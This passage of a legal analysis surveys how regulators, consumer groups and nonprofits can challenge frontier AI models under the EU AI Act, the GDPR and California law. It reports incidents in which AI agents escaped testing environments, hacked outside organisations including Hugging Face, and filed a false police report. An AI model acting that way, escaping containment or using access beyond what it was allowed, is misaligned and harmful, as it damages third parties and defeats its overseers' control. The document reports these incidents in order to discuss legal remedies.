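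A campaign group can file the same complaints as the Spanish user. It can also help a developer's employees use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the only anonymous route. It can raise concerns through the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, civil society groups and academics that only gives advice. In November the forum elected a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, as one of two co-chairs, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

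The group could also try to become a downstream provider. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge or for their own use. A nonprofit that built a small research assistant on a frontier model and used it in its Brussels office would arguably qualify, though nobody seems to have tested this. The AI Office might regard it as a trick, but the definition sets no minimum size and doesn't require the system to be a commercial product.

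### Complaints from companies that build on a model

The AI Office opened its complaints channel for downstream providers on July 31, 2026. The complainant completes, signs and emails a form explaining why it qualifies and how the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) encourages complainants to include supporting evidence.

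These companies know more than the public about a model's behaviour and receive technical documentation from its developer, but they have little reason to want the model withdrawn. A firm whose product depends on a model will usually want better documentation or a fix, and a withdrawal might put the firm out of business, as Legion LegalTech feared when Fable 5 became unavailable.

Potential complainants also have reason to keep quiet, because the channel isn't anonymous. The developer can read the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps the personal data in the file for ten years after closing it, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. Uuk warned that a developer could retaliate by raising prices, degrading the service or cutting the complainant off, and recommended treating the complainant's identity as confidential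 by default. The final regulation lets people ask the Commission to protect business secrets and other confidential information, but it has no specific rule on protecting a complainant's identity.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

A qualified alert is the route best suited to concerns about a frontier model. It comes from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appoints for two years at a time. The panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The panel doesn't need to show that the developer has broken a rule or that anyone has been harmed.

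An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only once it has received that information. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the AI Office can also simply close the alert. The FDA, by comparison, has taken more than a decade to answer some petitions.

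The panel can look for evidence before it votes. If 20 members agree, the member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse, but it must give the panel its reasons. The rules on closing an alert include no such requirement, and alerts aren't on the list of documents that the panel's secretariat must publish.

A campaign group can't vote on an alert or make the scientific panel hold a vote. It can send evidence to members, and the panel may hold a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask for one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. A nonprofit with good evidence that a model is dangerous would probably spend its time better persuading three members to request a hearing than filling in the public complaint form.

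### Collective actions by consumer groups

Consumer groups can bypass the AI Office by suing in a national court. Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by a 2020 EU directive on representative actions. The directive lets "qualified entities", mainly consumer organisations that a member state has approved, sue a company on behalf of consumers. They can seek compensation or an order to stop breaking the law. To get an order to stop, they must show a breach that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests, but they don't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless.

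Article 110 covers the whole Act, including the rules on general-purpose models. Most of the duties in Article 53 protect other companies or copyright owners, so a consumer group would struggle to use them. Article 55 is more promising. If a developer skipped the risk assessment for a model that millions of people use at home, a consumer group could argue that the omission might harm them all.

The developer's best defence would be that Article 88 gives enforcement to the Commission alone, so a national judge should not decide whether a risk assessment was good enough. The Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the biggest technology companies, seems to weaken that argument, because the Commission is its sole enforcer too and lawmakers still expressly allowed representative actions under it. Consumer groups have already brought collective actions against AI products, but no court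 appears to have decided whether Article 110, which allows representative actions under the AI Act, covers the duties for general-purpose models.

If a court did accept such a case, it would probably order the developer to do the missing assessment, and it might stop the developer from supplying the model in the meantime. The developer could then do the assessment and carry on, which would not satisfy a group that thinks the model should not exist. Many AI safety groups couldn't sue because they aren't approved consumer organisations. To sue in another member state, an entity needs at least a year of public work protecting consumers.

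### What the procedural rules give complainants

The Commission adopted its procedural regulation on July 20, 2026, and it took effect on August 10. Its provisions mostly protect the developer. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the developer can see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages. The draft had allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land (2026). The developer's outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted file.

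The only right a downstream provider gets is to be heard before the Commission closes proceedings that its complaint prompted. If the Commission never opens proceedings, the complainant has no right to a hearing, and the regulation sets no deadline for deciding whether to open them. Members of the public have no such right, even if their tip led the AI Office to start looking into the matter.

Uuk asked for published summaries of the Commission's evaluations and a formal way for civil society groups and independent researchers to submit evidence during proceedings, as interested third parties can in competition cases. The final text includes neither. It does reflect some of his other points by requiring outside experts to declare their interests and allowing the Commission to dismiss any expert whose independence is in serious doubt.

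AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, thought the draft gave the Commission too much power. It objected that "all levels of access granted to employees" would mean something different at every company, and that developers couldn't contest the terms of access before complying. The Commission kept the phrase, but the final text also requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation.

The lack of published findings matters more than the lack of hearings. An official evaluation of a frontier model would greatly help someone who wanted to sue in a national court, petition the panel or lobby a government, but at present the Commission could finish one without telling the public anything.

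### Taking the Commission to court

If the Commission shelves a complaint, the complainant's natural next step would be the General Court, the EU court that hears most challenges to Commission decisions. The procedural regulation has no provision on this, so the EU's general treaty rules apply. Under those rules, a person can challenge a decision that is addressed to them or is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The Commission would address a withdrawal request to the developer, so the developer could easily go to court. Everyone else would have to show direct and individual concern.

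The Court of Justice set a very strict test for individual concern in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the duty on them. The court held that a decision concerns someone individually only if it affects them because of something that distinguishes them from everyone else, as if the decision had been addressed to them. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone could import clementines.

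Anyone can use ChatGPT or become a victim of a pandemic, so neither is likely to single out a claimant under *Plaumann*. The court rejected a similar claim about climate change in 2021, when families from several countries argued that EU emissions targets were too weak. Climate change affected each of them differently, but the court said that was not enough to single them out. Under *Plaumann*, as under the US government's argument in the collider case, the more people a danger threatens, the harder it is for any one of them to sue. Associations face the same problem because they generally have standing only if their members do. Greenpeace lost on that point in 1998 in its challenge to EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands.

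People who complain to the Commission about cartels and monopolies have much stronger rights. Since the 1970s, EU courts have let complainants with a legitimate interest challenge the rejection of their complaints. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, held that the Commission doesn't have to investigate every complaint and can set priorities. But it must consider each complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, and judges can review those reasons. Complainants can also insist on a formal decision, which they can then challenge in court.

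The crux is whether AI Act complainants have enough rights in the procedure to get the same treatment. The three kinds of complaint seem to lead to different answers:

- **A downstream provider whose complaint led to proceedings** has a good case. The Commission must hear it and must close the proceedings by formal decision, much as in competition law.
- **A downstream provider whose complaint went nowhere** has a harder case. It can point out that Article 89 gives it a right to complain. The Commission would probably cite *max.mobil* (2005), in which a phone company had complained that Austria was favouring its state-owned rival. The Court of Justice held that the Commission's letter declining to act was not a decision the company could challenge.
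- **A member of the public** is very unlikely to succeed. Article 85 gives them no role in proceedings about a model, and *Plaumann* would probably block any argument based on the danger itself.

These are predictions, because enforcement is only four months old.

If a complainant won, the court would annul the rejection and the Commission would have to reconsider, but the court wouldn't order the model off the market. The Commission could also defend a refusal by pointing to its workload. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and a report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

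Anyone living in the EU can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman can criticise the Commission for ignoring a complaint or failing to explain itself, but can't overrule it.

### The agents that broke out

Two break-ins by AI agents were the AI Office's first important test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

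The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incident on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP account cited in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026).

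By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, as first reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. On October 9 the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the panel that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether they test models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

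Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the two break-ins. Both happened during tests, and Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. If the exemption covers them, the AI Office can act on the kind of accident that most worries people about frontier models only if it happens after release.

The Commission has two decent answers. First, Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to address risks that may come from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use, and that word would be odd to include if nothing before release counted. Second, the exemption ends once a model is on the market, so the Commission could argue that Article 55 still binds a developer testing a model it already sells. It would need to establish which models were involved and whether they were on sale in the EU at the time.

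A third, weaker argument is that hacking a real company counts as "testing in real world conditions", which the exemption doesn't cover. The Act defines that phrase as planned testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which doesn't describe an escape.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU.

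If proceedings open, the most likely outcomes are a fine or binding commitments on how the companies contain models during tests. Withdrawing a model from the market would be an odd remedy for an escape during a test, unless the Commission concluded that the models on sale were likely to do the same. The published accounts mention no complaint or qualified alert behind the requests. The AI Office was following up on the companies' own disclosures.

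## Privacy regulators and consumer groups in Europe

Europeans can't file a formal complaint about a general-purpose model under the AI Act, but they can under the GDPR if it concerns personal data. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT switched off throughout the country, more than three years before the European Commission had any power over models.

### What privacy law offers a challenger

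The GDPR gives people and regulators several tools:

- **Complaints (Article 77).** Anyone can complain to a privacy regulator about how a company uses their own data. If the regulator rejects the complaint, or hasn't reported back within three months, they can go to court.
- **Help from nonprofits (Article 80).** People can ask a nonprofit to complain or sue for them. Countries may also let nonprofits act when nobody has asked them to.
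- **Bans (Article 58).** A regulator can order a company to delete data or stop using it, temporarily or for good. It doesn't need a complaint first.
- **Urgent measures (Article 66).** A regulator that isn't in charge of a company can still act against it on its own territory, for up to three months.

In many EU countries, recognised consumer groups can also ask a civil court for an injunction. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2022 that a German consumer group could sue Meta over its use of data without identifying anyone whose rights Meta had breached. In the United States, *Summers* would have required the group to name an injured member.

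Developers train frontier models on huge collections of web pages, so many Europeans, including people who have never used a chatbot, could plausibly claim that a model was trained on their data. Proving it is harder, because only the developer can search the training data.

A company with an office in the EU normally answers to one "lead" regulator, in the country of its main establishment. For OpenAI, Meta and X, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

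### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator didn't need a petition to do this and acted on press reports of a data breach ten days earlier. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing that data, so it blocked Italian users.

On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made certain changes, and ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI had added a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, none of which changed what the model could do.

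The Garante kept investigating and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) describes this as the first GDPR fine over generative AI. The Garante found that OpenAI had started training without identifying a legal basis, failed to report the breach, given users too little information and had no system for checking their ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign.

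On March 18, 2026, Rome's civil court annulled the Garante's entire decision against OpenAI because the regulator no longer had the power to make it (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). OpenAI had set up an Irish company in March 2023, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024. This recognition came 20 days after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before it imposed the fine. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by the time of the recognition. The court held that the Garante should have handed the entire case to Ireland, as other national regulators had done with theirs.

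The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. She noted that a national regulator can still act in an emergency, in a purely local case, or if the lead regulator declines the case. The Garante could therefore probably repeat its 2023 ban only as a three-month emergency measure today.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* argues that the lead-regulator system concentrates power in one country and gives companies a reason to set up there. OpenAI doesn't seem to have set up in Ireland to avoid the ban by Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, since it created its Irish company six days earlier. But because companies have this incentive, someone who wants a privacy regulator to stop a leading model usually has to convince the Irish one.

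DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had no EU office when its chatbot became popular in January 2025, so any national regulator could act against it. After a complaint from the consumer network Euroconsumers, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what data the chatbot collected and where it was stored. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On January 30, a day after the app disappeared from Italian app stores, the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its latest model, R1, ten days earlier, so an Italian company could still download R1 and run it on its own servers without sending user data to DeepSeek.

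### Grok's training data

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has preferred to negotiate, but in August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts on Elon Musk's social network X to train xAI's chatbot Grok. Irish law lets the commission ask the court to suspend data processing when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights. No lead regulator in Europe had done this before, according to the commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

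X did not let Europeans opt out until months after it began using their posts. It agreed to stop using posts collected between May 7 and August 1, and the regulator dropped the case in September when X made that promise permanent. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) reported that X also agreed to delete the posts. The judge had remarked that X already seemed to be using the data to train Grok, but the regulator did not mention deleting or retraining a model in either of its announcements, and Grok stayed available throughout.

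The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The Board's answer, in December 2024, is useful to anyone who wants a model withdrawn. It said that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to delete part of the dataset, all of it, or even the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. But the Board added that the GDPR doesn't cover the use of a model if that use involves no personal data.

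It matters whether a trained model contains personal data, and regulators have found this hard to settle. In July 2024, Hamburg's privacy regulator published a paper saying that large language models do not contain personal data, but he abandoned that view in court ten months later.

In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a separate inquiry into whether training Grok on public posts was lawful. No European privacy regulator seems to have ordered a developer to delete a frontier model so far. The Irish regulator mostly gets results by asking companies to change their practices. In November 2026 X suspended AI training on information about other people that its Grok Bot agent had gathered, at the regulator's request, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On December 4 the Data Protection Commission announced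 in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages. Despite these concessions, the companies' agents remain on sale.

### Meta in the German courts

In June 2024 Meta told European users that it would train its AI on what they had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb said it had complained to regulators in 11 countries and asked them to use their urgent powers. Within days, the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and Meta waited about eleven months. It's hard to tell how much of the delay was due to noyb's complaints and how much to the regulator's own doubts.

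Meta announced in April 2025 that on May 27 it would start using people's public posts to train its AI. On May 12 the consumer protection organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop it. The court accepted that the organisation could sue before Meta had used any posts. It also held that the organisation could rely on the Digital Markets Act, even though the European Commission enforces that law. This might help a group that brings a similar case under Article 110 of the AI Act.

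The organisation lost on the merits on May 23. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the interests of the people concerned don't override. On a quick review, the judges thought Meta met this test because it was using only posts that adults had made public, it was removing some identifying details, and users could object. They also decided that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set didn't break the Digital Markets Act's rule against combining data, because Meta wasn't linking posts by the same person. The ruling in the urgent case is final, according to the law firm Loschelder (2025).

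In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) calls the court's reasoning fundamentally flawed and asks whether the judges were overwhelmed by a complex case or felt pressure not to interfere with AI. She relied partly on two people who attended the hearing, one of whom worked on the plaintiff's side. They told her that the judges said Meta's plan clearly broke the Digital Markets Act, then ruled the opposite way the next day. The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator had issued a one-page statement that Meta could go ahead if it took certain measures. Pesch thinks the court gave this far too much weight because the statement cited no provision of the GDPR. The Hamburg regulator told the court he would start an urgent procedure against Meta in Germany, but he dropped the plan after the ruling, and Meta began training on schedule.

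A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again in another German court on June 27. The court dismissed the case on August 12, ruling that it was not urgent because SOMI had known about Meta's plans since April 14. A group that wants an urgent order in Germany therefore has a few weeks to act, usually before anyone outside the company knows much about the training.

### Grok's undressing tool

In late December 2025, X let users edit any picture on the platform with Grok, and many of them used it to undress people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

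Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, blocking Grok in January 2026. Both restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists the bans alongside a British privacy probe and a French police raid on X's Paris offices.

The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) notes that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok. One had rated the spread of child abuse images a low risk. The Irish regulator opened an inquiry on February 17. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

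Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, decided that regulators were moving too slowly and filed for an urgent order against xAI and two X companies on February 19 (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*). It won 35 days later. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue in the public interest if the suit fits its stated purpose, and the Amsterdam District Court (2026) held that Offlimits didn't have to name its supporters or prove how many it had.

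xAI's lawyers had written on March 6 that Grok couldn't produce sexual images of real people without consent. On March 9 Offlimits used it to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing. xAI also told the court that no safeguard can be 100% effective, which sat badly with its claim that such images were impossible. The judge ruled that xAI hadn't shown that its safeguards worked and that Offlimits had raised reasonable doubt. Public Citizen's tyre case failed because the group couldn't prove how much danger the weaker rule created. In Amsterdam, it was the company that had to be convincing.

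xAI also argued that its users made the images and Grok was only a tool. The judge replied that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is liable for them.

The order forbids xAI to undress people who live in the Netherlands in images without their explicit consent, and to produce or distribute child sexual abuse images there. X may not offer Grok on its platform while xAI is in breach. Each company faces a penalty of €100,000 for each day it violates the order, up to €10 million. Offlimits says the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives. The wording has that effect only if xAI can't find a way to tell, because the judge deliberately limited the order to harm in the Netherlands.

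### Why the services came back

These cases show that privacy law can force a whole service offline quickly, as Italy did with ChatGPT within days. But the regulator or nonprofit always objected to something specific, such as the missing age check or the undressing tool, and the company could keep or restore the service by fixing it. The Amsterdam order, for example, lets X offer Grok as long as xAI obeys the two bans. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it first denied that the law applied to it at all.

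This is a reasonable outcome for the people who brought the complaints. Offlimits wanted Grok to stop generating images that undress people, and did not object to uses such as writing emails. Someone who thinks Grok is too dangerous to exist would not have got what they wanted from any of these cases.

The undressing tool led to a law against the ability itself. According to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent*, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI tools that undress people on the day of the Amsterdam ruling. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether regulators should have enforced the existing rules vigorously instead. With the ban in place, future complainants will no longer have to explain why undressing someone is a misuse of that person's data.

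### Is a dangerous model a privacy problem?

Someone worried about biological weapons might still be tempted to use the GDPR because, unlike the AI Act, it gives ordinary people a regulator who has to answer them and a judge who can review the answer. They could cite the requirement that a company assess the impact of any data processing likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms", which include the right to life, and consult the regulator before starting if it can't bring that risk down. The legitimate-interest test also weighs a company's interests against people's fundamental rights, so a challenger could argue that no commercial interest outweighs a risk of mass death.

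For a regulator to act under the GDPR, the risk has to come from the use of personal data. A model learns virology from papers and textbooks. If the developer removed every name and address from the training data, it would comply much better with the GDPR, but the model would be just as good at virology. A regulator who banned the model to prevent a biological attack would have to explain how protecting somebody's data prevents it, and the developer would have strong grounds for appeal.

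Pesch comes closest to making the wider argument. She says the Cologne court should have considered every possible use of Llama, the general-purpose model Meta was training, including hiring and government decisions, and that judges can't let training go ahead while experts know so little about the risks. This is an argument for caution about a general-purpose model as such, but the harms she has in mind are leaked data, false statements about real people and biased decisions, all of which involve personal data. Her argument would have to be extended a long way to cover risks such as pathogens.

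Hacking is a better fit for a privacy complaint. An AI agent that breaks into a company and copies its customer records has clearly misused personal data, and those customers could complain. If any of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked in 2026 held such records, a privacy regulator might have a case. The case would probably end in an order to contain the models properly during tests, as would the Commission's inquiries.

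A broader worry is that privacy law already covers too much. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that it was becoming "the law of everything", because almost any information can relate to somebody. Regulators who stretch it to cover models' dangerous abilities would be judging matters they have no expertise in. They would also be bypassing lawmakers' decision to give the Commission sole charge of the AI Act's rules for models. And if regulators can ban a model for one reason while citing another, neither the developer nor the public can know what would make it acceptable.

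I think the part of the Amsterdam ruling unrelated to privacy is the stronger precedent for an objection to dangerous capability.

Child sexual abuse images of people who don't exist may involve no personal data, so Offlimits based its claim about those images on ordinary Dutch tort law. The judge held that making it possible to generate them breached the unwritten standard of proper conduct towards others that applies to everyone in the Netherlands. A nonprofit could argue that offering a model that readily helps people make weapons breaches the same standard.

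Dutch courts have let nonprofits make large claims of this kind before. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45% by 2030, in a case brought by environmental groups. An appeal court threw out the target in 2024 but agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions.

A case about pathogens would be harder to prove than Offlimits' case was. Everyone in the Amsterdam courtroom agreed that the images were unacceptable, and Offlimits could show the judge a video that Grok had made that month. A group worried about pathogens could show, perhaps in a closed hearing, that a model's filters fail, but it would also have to persuade the judge that the model's answers would significantly help an attacker. The Amsterdam order suggests that even if the group succeeded, the judge would only tell the developer to fix the filters.

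## Lawsuits to halt frontier models in US state courts

On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop five leading AI developers from building anything more capable than the models they already have. The order would be much broader than the one Offlimits won against Grok in Amsterdam.

The plaintiffs sued in state court under state law. Article III, which limits who may sue in federal court, doesn't bind state courts. California has its own test, which nonprofits can pass more easily than the federal one. State attorneys general can sue without an injury of their own. Nine have sued OpenAI since June, and all nine are seeking some limit on the models it develops next.

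### What the nonprofits want

The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit for them against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They call five business practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

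1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
2. developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would stop the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing. The other would stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research into more capable AI.

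Neither order would take an existing model off the market. But the first would cover models that a company builds and uses only internally, which most other legal routes don't cover. The first order would also be hard to write. A new model might be better than the old one at coding but worse at biology, and a judge would need a way to decide whether it counts as "more capable" before punishing the company for breaking the order.

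The nonprofits rely on two kinds of evidence, the first of which is a list of recent incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents and went unnoticed by OpenAI for days. It also alleges that other agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

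The July incident is the best documented, because OpenAI has acknowledged it and Hugging Face has published its own findings. None of the incidents came close to the disaster the nonprofits want to prevent. But they show agents doing things their developers didn't intend, and a judge can check what happened without predicting the future.

The second kind of evidence is the companies' own statements. A plaintiff can generally use a company's statements against it in court. The nonprofits quote the chief executives of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and a Google DeepMind paper that mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

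Some of these quotations would be weaker evidence in court than they seem. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, but he was talking about the future of AI as a whole, not the next version of Claude. Sam Altman's remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before any of the models in question existed.

Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 10 may be more useful. In it, the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the insurance industry could underwrite. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in these documents, so they word them carefully. But lawyers fill the risk section of such filings with everything that could conceivably go wrong.

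### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, but it can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. Judges can issue an injunction against a business that only "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so a plaintiff doesn't have to wait for the harm. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction or their money back, but not damages.

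Public nuisance is one of the laws the nonprofits rely on. In California, a nuisance includes anything "injurious to health" that interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it is public when it affects a whole community at once. According to Swenson, the nonprofits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems.

Nuisance law began with blocked roads and foul smells, but California courts have applied it to products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly created, or helped to create, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. After years of public warnings, AI developers would find it harder than most companies to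 deny knowing that their product is dangerous.

The best guide to how a judge might treat a nuisance claim is *Sierra Club, Inc. v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, in which several environmental nonprofits sued Exxon for making single-use plastics that it allegedly knew nobody could dispose of safely. In 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the nuisance claim. Exxon argued that this was really a product-liability case, and that a manufacturer creates a nuisance only if it promotes a product for a hazardous use. The judge rejected both arguments, ruling that making and distributing the plastics was enough if Exxon knew they would cause pollution.

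The nonprofits suing the AI companies could use nearly all of that reasoning. Timing would be a harder issue for them, because in that case the plastic was already on the beaches. Courts do sometimes stop a nuisance before it happens, but they normally require the harm to be likely, not merely possible. The railway that won its case over a mine under a mountainside is an exception.

The nonprofits may also have trouble proving causation when a human criminal does the damage. In 2005 a California appeals court rejected nuisance claims against gun manufacturers because the plaintiffs had reached "too far back in the chain of distribution". A developer whose model helped somebody make a weapon would cite that case. The case would help a developer much less if its agents broke into a computer system during its own test, because no independent criminal would be involved. The nonprofits' strongest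 claims are therefore those about the fourth and fifth practices, although these are also the practices a company could fix without giving up more capable models.

The judge dismissed the environmental groups' UCL claim against Exxon but let their nuisance claim proceed. This is bad news for the nonprofits suing the AI companies, because they sued under the UCL and use nuisance to support that claim. If their UCL claim fails, they'll need to sue for nuisance directly, which has stricter rules.

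### Standing by spending money

Until 2004, anyone could sue on behalf of the public under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), even if the business had not harmed them. That rule would have helped opponents of frontier AI. But business groups complained that lawyers were using the law to extract money from small firms, and voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to plaintiffs who were injured and lost money or property because of the practice.

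Nonprofits can still meet that test by diverting their own resources, as Justice Evans held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). The association, which represents more than 37,000 doctors, learned in 2010 that the insurer Aetna was threatening to drop doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association's staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, writing a three-page guide for doctors, talking to Aetna and asking state regulators to step in. Two lower courts ruled that the association had no standing because it had spent the time helping its members, as it always did. The state Supreme Court unanimously disagreed.

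A nonprofit now has to show four things:

1. **The loss was its own.** Harm to its members doesn't count.
2. **It lost money or property.** Staff time qualifies, even if the staff are on salaries, because the organisation could have used those hours on something else. The amount can be tiny.
3. **It was responding to a threat to its mission.** The mission has to be genuine, and the organisation must have had it before the threat arose.
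4. **The spending was separate from the lawsuit.** Preparing the case doesn't count.

At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023) notes that the doctors' association didn't have to be Aetna's customer or competitor to sue. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 200 to 250 hours of staff time the association lost would be worth $10,000 to $12,500. Most nonprofits that work on AI could afford that.

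The US Supreme Court rejected a similar theory in the mifepristone case a year later. The California theory avoids several problems that would defeat a federal suit. The nonprofits don't need half a million members or an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because the injury is the money they have already spent. Evans also noted that Proposition 64 left out the federal rule that winning must be likely to fix the injury. A federal judge might dismiss the case because Chinese developers would carry on regardless, but in California that objection would come up only when the judge decided whether to grant an injunction.

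The four plaintiffs say that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. Whether that satisfies the test probably depends on the plaintiff. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so more capable models plainly threaten its mission, but the companies will ask what other work it had to give up. Public Citizen has campaigned on many issues, including drug and car safety, so it could give concrete examples of projects that lost staff. However, it would have to explain how a future superintelligence threatens its mission more than anybody else's.

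The nonprofits also need to connect their spending to each company and each practice. Hours spent responding to the OpenAI escape are a loss resulting from what OpenAI did, but not obviously from anything Meta did or from plans to build superintelligence.

### Did the nonprofits injure themselves?

The companies will probably argue that the nonprofits chose to spend the money. Soon after the Aetna ruling, JD Supra (2023), a site where law firms publish commentary, published a warning to businesses that an organisation might now be able to sue "simply because it chose to divert resources". Evans addressed that objection by requiring a pre-existing mission and excluding litigation costs, which rules out groups formed to sue.

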